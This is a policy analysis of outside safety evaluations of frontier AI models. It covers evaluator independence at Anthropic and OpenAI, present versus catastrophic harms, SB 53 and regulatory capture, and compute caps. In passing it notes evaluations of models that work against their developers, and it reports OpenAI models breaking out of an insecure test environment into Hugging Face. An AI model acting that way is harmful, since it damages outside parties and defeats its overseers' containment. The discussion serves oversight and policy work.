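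METR has been fairly modest about its role. It once wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and it called that early work informal pilots. When readers asked about its GPT-5 evaluation, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had redacted, including details of OpenAI's assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said the redactions hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review the text, because METR didn't intend the report as formal oversight.

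METR (2026) disclosed similar terms for its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2. It worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's documentation for the model. An attentive reader can learn this from METR's note, but someone who hears only that "METR tested the model" will probably assume more independence than METR claims.

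### Evaluators inside the companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard for independence under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Under the new terms, Anthropic can no longer veto METR's reports, as it could the earlier reviews, but it can still redact them. For the two reports METR published in November, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR staff received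 company hardware, a workspace and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors with narrower roles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different promise, made under a White House accord, and didn't mention Altman's. The terms of the five arrangements differ considerably:

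| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, with employee-like access | Its risk assessments, though Anthropic could redact any non-public information from those published in November |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
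| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, over four months | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment tests, over six weeks | A report that excludes results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, using tools that read a model's internal activity | Findings as the work progresses, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

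Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce but covers its computing costs, approves the staff who take part, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce keeps editorial control and plans to publish which requests OpenAI declined. It will also send the full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

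Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits in public an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

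Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for this kind of work yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

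The limits soon led to a public dispute. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. The dispute supports the premise that evaluators depend on developers, since OpenAI could apparently narrow the work after announcing it. But Apollo complained during the pilot, which is evidence against the adviser's further claim, based on conversations with insiders, that evaluators can't criticize AI companies publicly without losing access.

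If OpenAI described a narrow review as thorough, that would be safety-washing. The evaluators' right to disclose the limits of their work protects against this, because Transluce and Apollo can contradict the company. It does much less to prevent legitimation, since people may be reassured just to hear that outsiders are involved.

### What defenders say about independence

Several commenters on the LessWrong post defended the evaluators. One pointed out that few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, so most of these people have worked at AI companies or know others who do. Banking has the same problem, because good regulators need to understand banks and often move between government and Wall Street. The commenter thought critics should look at evaluators' decisions instead of inferring bad behavior from their friendships. The adviser had mentioned, for instance, that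 a former head of safety at the US government's AI institute once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. Another commenter replied that this had been nine years earlier.

The adviser answered that personal ties are still evidence, because people who choose to live and work together are more likely to see things the same way. Decisions are better evidence, but outsiders often can't see them. Banking is also an awkward precedent for defenders, because a bank supervisor may have friends at the bank but also has a government salary and legal powers. The comparison addresses Gyges' complaint about METR's social ties but not the one about its lack of authority. Another commenter wanted at least some competent evaluators from outside this social circle. Accenture may be one, although a consulting firm has its own reasons to stay on good terms with large companies.

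A stronger defense is that evaluators have published findings that companies can't have welcomed. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best example, since an evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would be very unlikely to have written them. But METR agreed each time with Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk. The published record doesn't show whether this was because the risk was low or because disagreeing with a conclusion is harder than criticizing the reasoning behind it.

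The UK AI Security Institute got no early access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released soon after the institute reported the Mythos 5 attacks. Nobody has shown that Anthropic was retaliating, but other evaluators could see the episode as a reason to be careful.

Commenters also argued that evaluators had helped to pass laws, including the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Lawmakers find it easier to require something that already exists, and evaluators who are already at work give them something to require. Those laws drew on companies' existing safety frameworks, which fits this argument. But it doesn't show that the laws would have failed without evaluators, or that stricter ones wouldn't have passed in their place.

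### What would show that testing legitimizes scaling

A survey experiment could test the legitimation argument, though none seems to have been published. Researchers could describe the same AI model to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one group that outside evaluators had tested it and found a low risk, and ask both whether they support restrictions on more powerful models. If an accurate description of the test, including its limitations, reduced support for restrictions, that would be legitimation, but if support fell only when the description exaggerated how thorough the test was, the problem would be safety-washing.

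Researchers could also search hearings, veto messages and floor speeches, and count how many lawmakers cite an evaluation as a reason not to act and how many cite one as a reason to act. The opposition to SB 1047 is close to an example of the first, but members of Congress argued that there was little evidence of danger, not that a test had shown models to be safe. The ControlAI adviser reports from experience that outsiders take evaluators' silence as reassurance. Someone who lobbies on AI would be well placed to notice this, but the adviser also works with an organization that competes with evaluators for money and staff, and ends the post by inviting readers to support that organization instead.

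Amodei's September proposal is perhaps the clearest case of a company using evaluators to make its plans more acceptable. He called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of promises to slow down. Gyges fears that such an arrangement could replace real oversight. But in November Amodei also asked for legislation that would bind his own company, so he evidently didn't treat METR's presence as a reason to avoid regulation.

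The best-documented political reaction to an outside evaluation went against the legitimation argument. According to NPR, METR's November report on how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research led some people in the field to call for new regulation. But that report was alarming, and the legitimation argument is mainly about reassuring ones. Reassuring reports rarely make news, so if a legislator drops a bill because of one, there may be no public record of it.

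## Present harms and catastrophic risks as rival priorities

Some critics would object to dangerous capability evaluations even if the tests were accurate and fully independent, because they think the tests target the wrong harms. They argue that public money, expert attention and legal text go to rare catastrophes, while harms that people already suffer go largely unmeasured, including discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes, abuse of the workers who label data, and damage to users' mental health. They think testing makes people worry about the wrong part of AI, which differs from the legitimation argument that testing makes people too relaxed about it.

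The critique became prominent around the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (AlgoSoc, 2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology accused the summit's organizers of drawing attention away from documented harms and human rights violations. Earlier that year, Lazar and Nelson had pointed out in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that AI companies were reportedly spending heavily on safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems.

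The critique contains three claims, and someone could accept one without the others:

- A catastrophe is unlikely.
- Present harms deserve priority even if a catastrophe isn't unlikely.
- Testing a model by itself misses harm that arises when people use it.

Dobbe makes all three. Lazar and Nelson mainly make the last one. They want a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it. They think this approach would limit potential dangers as well as current ones.

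### Whether a catastrophe is likely

Dobbe wrote that only science fiction offered any proof of the superintelligence scenarios discussed at Bletchley. Some of his allies still hold this view. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports the linguist Emily Bender's view that current AI tools share little with the thinking machines of fiction, and that the tools' immediate risks are more worrying. In the May 2026 podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna mocked Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI as an existential threat.

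Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also doubts some of the evidence for narrower dangers. She called Anthropic's announcement of Mythos "a marketing post" and objected that the company hadn't compared Mythos with existing security tools or said how often the model reported flaws that weren't real. Both are reasonable things to ask for, but the evidence that models can hack has become much stronger since that announcement in April, for instance through OpenAI's tests of Astra.

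None of this shows that human extinction is likely. But a government that dismisses that risk still has good reason to test models for hacking ability, so the claim that catastrophe is unlikely is now a weak objection to cybersecurity tests. It is a stronger objection to tests for loss of control, where the threat scenario itself is disputed.

### Which harms should come first

Someone who takes catastrophic risks seriously may still put present harms first, because their victims are easy to identify and people can see whether a remedy works. Tests for some present harms can also be more conclusive. Seth and Sankarapu distrust behavioral tests as evidence about hidden objectives but think such tests are often adequate for checking demographic bias.

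Ranking the two kinds of harm also requires a value judgment. Suppose one technology kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000 people at once. The expected number of deaths is the same, but anyone who especially wants to avoid mass-casualty events will consider the second worse.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) take this distinction between individual and societal risk from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought democracies weigh both kinds of risk, and that a technologist's job ends with measuring risk. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies also decide how much risk is acceptable. They contrast the companies' vague terms with the numerical levels that engineers use for safety-critical systems. At the strictest level, a safety function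 may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed.

This is a good objection to letting developers set their own thresholds, but it doesn't show that present harms should come first. An elected legislature could decide that preventing catastrophes deserves more money.

Defenders of testing also argue that governments should concentrate on safety work that companies won't do by themselves. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost to society is $10 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it will spend far too little on prevention. By contrast, a chatbot that insults customers costs its developer money fairly quickly, so the developer already has a reason to fix it.

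The argument works for severe risks, but it also applies to many present harms. People who appear in sexual deepfakes usually aren't customers of the company whose model produced them, and neither are the workers who label its data. The company has little commercial reason to measure how either group is harmed, so there is a case for publicly funding that measurement too.

### Budgets and legal priorities

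Government budgets offer one way to check whether testing for catastrophic risks displaces work on present harms. The British figures below come from the UK's science department (DSIT, 2025) and the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The American figures come from a letter by members of the House of Representatives, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

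| Recipient | Funding |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year through 2029/30 |
| AI programs of the UK's main research funder | £1.6 billion over four years |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
| All AI research and measurement at CAISI's parent agency, NIST | $55 million, including CAISI's $10 million |

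The UK institute's £240 million over four years is about 0.4% of the science department's research budget. The American center receives even less. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it had received $10 million a year for three years in a row. The Institute for Progress also counts a government loan, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million, and estimates that even a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year.

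Sums this small can't have left public work on discrimination or fraud short of money. Some of that work doesn't compete for the same funds. Ofcom, which regulates online harms in Britain, covers the cost of that work with fees from the companies it regulates, according to its *Online safety fees*. The critics may have a better case about private money. AlgorithmWatch, for example, points to the grants that OpenAI has offered since 2023 for research on aligning superhuman AI. But a company that stopped funding such research wouldn't necessarily spend the money on bias.

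Legal texts offer mixed evidence on whether the two priorities compete. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety problem. California's SB 53, by contrast, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that harms a thousand users one at a time falls outside that definition. Yet lawmakers evidently had time for both kinds of harm. In 2025, California also passed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act against sexual deepfakes.

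The critics' best evidence comes from changes at two government institutes. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

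Both changes narrowed what "safety" meant in government, but neither shows that catastrophic risk had taken priority over present harms. Seth and Sankarapu see the renamings as part of a retreat from testing for catastrophes before release. They note that the theme of the international AI summits moved from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. A political turn toward growth and national security could explain why governments both lost interest in bias and talked less about catastrophe.

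The American center has since changed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. None of this suggests that the government favors this kind of testing over work on present harms.

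### What developers and researchers measure

Published evaluations show researchers' priorities in more detail than budgets do. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) collected the safety evaluations they knew of as of October 2023. They found 83 on stereotyping and other harms of representation, though 60 of these covered only text and 17% dealt with bias about gender and occupation. They found especially few on leaks of private or hazardous information, loss of human control, and economic and environmental damage. These gaps include both present harms and possible catastrophes, so researchers in 2023 weren't simply neglecting one for the other.

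*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects, such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that difference probably comes from the method, since the researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, while a developer scored zero on any subject it left out. Outsiders also can't fill every gap in developers' reporting. They rarely have the information to study the labor behind data and content moderation, which only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned.

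Developers have also become less open about some subjects. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Scores for bias also generally fell, although they rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the study's last quarter.

The developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave other reasons for what looks like displacement. One said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Of these three kinds of harm, offensive and otherwise sensitive content got the most attention, which interviewees connected with companies' fear for their reputations. Reuel and colleagues left out joint reports with METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute because these covered subjects such as biosecurity.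 Their data therefore can't show whether testing for catastrophes displaced other testing.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found experimentally that people who had seen apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as alert to its present harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, which gives the sample size as 10,800, treats this as a refutation of the claim that catastrophic risks distract from present harms. The finding does refute that claim about ordinary people's worries, but it doesn't settle how institutions behave, because a legislative committee can't divide its time between two issues as easily as a person can worry about both.

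### Methods and institutions that serve both

Many researchers reject the idea that the two fields have to compete. Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Lazar helped organize a meeting at Stanford between AI safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes judging all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, whether they concern bias or superintelligence.

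The two fields can use many of the same methods. Testers who try to get past a filter on virology questions can use similar techniques on a filter against sexual deepfakes, and an office that collects reports of dangerous incidents can also collect reports of fraud. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues discuss extortion and non-consensual intimate images together with cyberattacks, as forms of misuse. But sharing an institution doesn't guarantee equal attention. The British institute kept AI-enabled fraud and child sexual abuse in its remit when it dropped bias.

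The incidents of 2026 also made it harder to separate present harms from future ones. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, their hacking ability harmed an actual company. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte cited the break-in the same week as evidence that CAISI's work was urgent. He thought the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year, five times what his bill provided.

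Khlaaf instead concluded that ordinary security engineering could have prevented the break-in. In comments collected by the AI Now Institute, she said that OpenAI had given its models "a task with poor parameters" and that isolated test environments are notoriously insecure. This one, she said, was never truly sealed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. She may be right, but an ordinary mistake had such serious consequences only because the models were capable of exploiting it. The incident supports both capability testing and Khlaaf's demand that developers follow the safety practices of older industries.

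### Harm that arises in use

Critics can argue that testing a model alone misses harm in use without taking a position on how likely a catastrophe is. Gebru (2026), in *Frugal AI*, gives the example of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which doctors have used to transcribe patient notes and which sometimes invents text. In one case it turned a remark about someone wearing a necklace into a statement that he had a "terror knife" and had killed people. The original recording wasn't kept, so nobody could check what the speaker had said. A laboratory test could measure how often Whisper invents text, but the harm also depends on whether the clinic keeps its recordings and the doctor rereads the notes.

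Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". They divide evaluation into three layers, which cover the model's capabilities, how people interact with it, and its effects on society, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, evaluators would ask how often a model produces false statements, whether readers believe them, and whether public trust in the media declines.

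Dangerous capability evaluators already do some of this. Uplift studies belong to the second layer because they measure what people achieve with a model's help. For biological weapons, the third layer would include whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders. But few evaluations of any kind go beyond the first layer. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that by December 2023 less than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for human interaction and less than 10% considered the broader context. Those figures are three years old, and uplift studies have since become more common.

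Mental health shows why the outer layers matter. A lonely user might become dependent on a chatbot over several months even if each of its replies would look acceptable to a tester. To detect this, researchers would have to follow users over time, which no test of the model before release could replace. They would need the developer's data to do so on a large scale.

Gebru and Dobbe argue that general-purpose models can't be made safe at all. Gebru's reason is that nobody has defined the models' task. A speech-recognition system has a known input and a correct output, whereas ChatGPT can take almost any input and produce almost any output. Dobbe concludes that testing or licensing such models "will never be able to resolve" the problem. Both prefer to judge AI tools in the settings where people use them. Their argument is a strong reason to distrust a general certificate of safety, but a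 weaker reason to stop testing for specific dangers, since an evaluator can learn that a model writes working cyberattacks without knowing everything else it might do.

Studying harm in use is less suitable when the harm is sudden and severe. A regulator can improve the rules for chatbots after seeing how they affect the first million users, but it can't responsibly wait to see whether one of those users builds a biological weapon. Testing for that danger has to happen before release, and it still has to cover more than the model. A novice who fails with a chatbot alone might succeed with the help of a careless DNA supplier, just as a transcription error might harm a patient whose doctor never rereads the notes.

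## Compliance costs, market entry and regulatory capture

Studying the harm AI systems cause in use, as well as their dangerous abilities, would make testing more expensive, and some critics think developers already face too many demands. They argue that tests are too expensive and take too long, that the same expense is harder for a small company to bear than a large one, and that leading companies shape the tests to suit themselves. The last is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry influences the rules meant to control it in its own favor.

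### What testing costs

In its August 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated that the state's Department of Justice would need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly for eight staff. The estimate is for a version of the bill that still required outside audits, and it does not include developers' costs.

The largest developers probably pay little extra because of SB 53. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill would formalize what many frontier companies already do. A newcomer would have to build a testing program from nothing.

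The tests themselves can be expensive. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that each undisclosed software flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so a hacking test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. Axios also reports that larger tests use more and more computing power. Trials with people add further costs. In the virus trial that Righetti proposed, each participant would get $50,000, so 60 participants would cost $3 million, not counting laboratories and staff.

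### The same cost for a small and a large developer

If a testing program costs $5 million a year regardless of company size, a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend 25% of it on testing, while a leading developer with $20 billion would spend 0.025%. Delay also hurts the startup more. If it has enough cash for 12 months, two months of testing would use up a sixth of that time, while the leading developer could keep selling its older models.

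This comparison exaggerates the problem for frontier models, because a company that can train one has usually raised far more than $20 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A $5 million testing program would have added less than 5% to that cost, probably too little to keep a company out of the market. The objection is stronger against rules that cover cheaper models. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's computing threshold.

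Governments could also pay part of the cost. SB 53 calls for a plan to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research and safety testing, but only if the legislature funds it.

### Exemptions for small developers

SB 53 bases developers' obligations on both compute and revenue. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must report serious incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Only developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The $5 million program in the example would cost those companies less than 1% of revenue. Under the $100 million threshold that legislators originally set, it could have cost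 up to 5%.

The exemption largely answers the complaint about costs, but it may leave dangerous models untested. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected that small companies can build risky models too, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. Governor Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047. The trade groups may have been sincere, but their larger members would also benefit if smaller rivals had to comply.

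Lowering the revenue threshold would burden more small firms, but raising it would exempt a larger number of risky models. Lawmakers could ease this tradeoff by requiring cheap screening tests from every developer above the compute threshold, and expensive tests only for models that score high on the screening. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, and may propose criteria based on capability.

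Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder to fit into these categories. A small company that uses modest computing power to adapt one probably has no duties under SB 53, because the law applies to those who train frontier models. The original developer's responsibilities are less clear. The trade groups wanted a provision stating that these responsibilities end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified the model.

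A developer can't monitor or withdraw a copy of a model that someone else is running, which is a fair objection to holding it responsible for every later modification. But some modifications, such as removing a model's refusals, are easy to predict, and evaluators can test them before release. A law could require developers to test cheap, predictable modifications without making them answer for extensive retraining by strangers.

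Testing rules could hurt companies that adapt open models even if the rules exempt them. If a large developer keeps its weights private because of a bad test result, the smaller companies lose the model they would have built on.

### What SB 53 dropped

The table compares SB 1047 with its successor, using the committee's analysis and a summary by the law firm ZwillGen.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
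|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security measures and the ability to shut the model down completely | No equivalent duties |
| Before release | Assess the model, and don't release it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish summaries of assessments made under the company's own framework |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
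| Updating which models are covered | A new state board | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to which models SB 1047 covered. He thought the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of large models, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He also thought it might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous.

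Business groups also fought the lighter bill. The Chamber of Commerce and its two allies called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations. They also thought quarterly reports to the state on internal models were unnecessary. Two other groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. Anthropic supported it and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

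To address the opposition, legislators weakened SB 53 further. They removed annual outside audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and let companies withhold their risk assessments of internal models from the public. The burden on small firms can't explain these changes, because the same amendments exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of the law.

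Seth and Sankarapu write that SB 53 "kept the claims and dropped the teeth". The law still allows fines, but they are much smaller than those in SB 1047, which would have allowed a $10 million penalty for a first offense involving a model that used $100 million of computing. A single fine under SB 53 is smaller than the yearly testing budget in the example, so a company that cared only about money might prefer paying the fine to testing.

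CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills through June 2026, found a similar pattern elsewhere. The strictest proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

### Whether capture makes rules too strict or too weak

People who want less regulation often suspect that leading developers exaggerate the danger of AI to get rules that only they can afford to follow. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes a leaked draft of the order, which blamed laws such as California's on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

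AI regulators are easy for the industry to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons: the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the dominant companies for help. Dangerous capability testing fits this description well, since developers run most of the tests and write their own thresholds.

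But capture can also weaken rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence. The experts mainly feared that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized certain goals. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss) as a channel of influence, thirteen named advocacy, and ten named the capture of academic research. The interviews don't measure how much influence companies actually have.

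Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, go further and treat complaints about regulation as part of regulatory capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the industry narratives they found most often were that "regulation stifles innovation" and that rules are "red tape". Companies clearly benefit when lawmakers believe these claims, but they may still be true of a particular rule, and adding up what the rule costs is the way to check.

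Even some opponents of central regulation doubt that technology companies want strict rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a single government regulator would be open to capture, but also observes that the industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. It presents other groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, health care companies and the media, as a greater concern. The fight over SB 53 mostly supports this view, since industry groups tried to weaken the bill. The main exception was their request that it cover smaller developers.

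### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In June 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic publicly asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one. On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been privately showing to lawmakers, and many safety advocates thought it fell well short of that standard.

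Under Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill, outside evaluators would check developers' models for catastrophic risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

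*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves and never allows the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Under the draft, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim still thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules for company security, failures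 of containment and automated research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. He promised to revise the wording on state laws, partly to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court soon afterward.

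The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wants to price out smaller rivals, because evaluators that compete on price would make testing cheaper for everyone. It is much more consistent with the fear that regulation will be weak. But the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so the company had an understandable reason to want a judge involved.

### Approval without public criteria

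Critics from several political camps share this concern about government discretion. The benchmark in the June executive order is classified, and the rest of the testing framework is secret too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get a model approved.

*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) makes the free-market case against reviewing models before release. Loesel argues that an administration that controls releases can demand concessions. It might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, where companies had to register their algorithms from 2022 and undergo security assessments from 2023. Regulators later began withholding approval until a model's politics satisfied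 them.

The Center for American Progress, a center-left think tank, similarly warns that without public rules, the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee.

Discretion can also keep out new companies. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order never defines the "trusted partners" who get early access to new models, and that officials were to design the framework together with AI developers. Companies with good connections could help write rules that entrench their lead. One law firm advised clients to approach the agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners. A small company that could afford every test might still lack that access to officials, and exempting it from testing wouldn't help.

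These critics disagree about the remedy. Loesel prefers voluntary testing by CAISI. But OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 was also officially voluntary, so a voluntary program doesn't prevent pressure. The Center for American Progress would have Congress give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

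If officials published the standards, new companies would know what they have to achieve, and courts could more easily check whether officials had treated two developers alike. Officials could publish the thresholds and procedures but keep the test questions secret.

Court review is harder to design because it takes time. A law could let officials block a model immediately for a short period, then require them to justify the decision to a judge. That would protect the public in an emergency and give the developer a chance to reply. The length of the block would matter most to small companies, because a startup with only one product might not survive the almost three weeks that Anthropic went without Fable.

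## Compute caps, liability and licensing as alternatives

A government could cap the computing power that goes into AI, make developers pay for the harm they cause, or require a license, all without waiting for a test result. Premise 5 of the case for evaluations is that testing doesn't crowd out measures that would work better, so it matters how well these structural measures would work. For each one, lawmakers need to know what officials would have to measure, when it would take effect, how it could fail, and whether it would still depend on evaluations.

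### Compute caps

A compute cap bans training runs that use more than a set number of calculations, regardless of what the finished model could do. Inspectors can check compliance from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second would reach a cap of 10^25 calculations after about 29 days. Because a cap takes effect before the model exists, it also reduces the dangers of training and internal use, which pre-release tests come too late to prevent.

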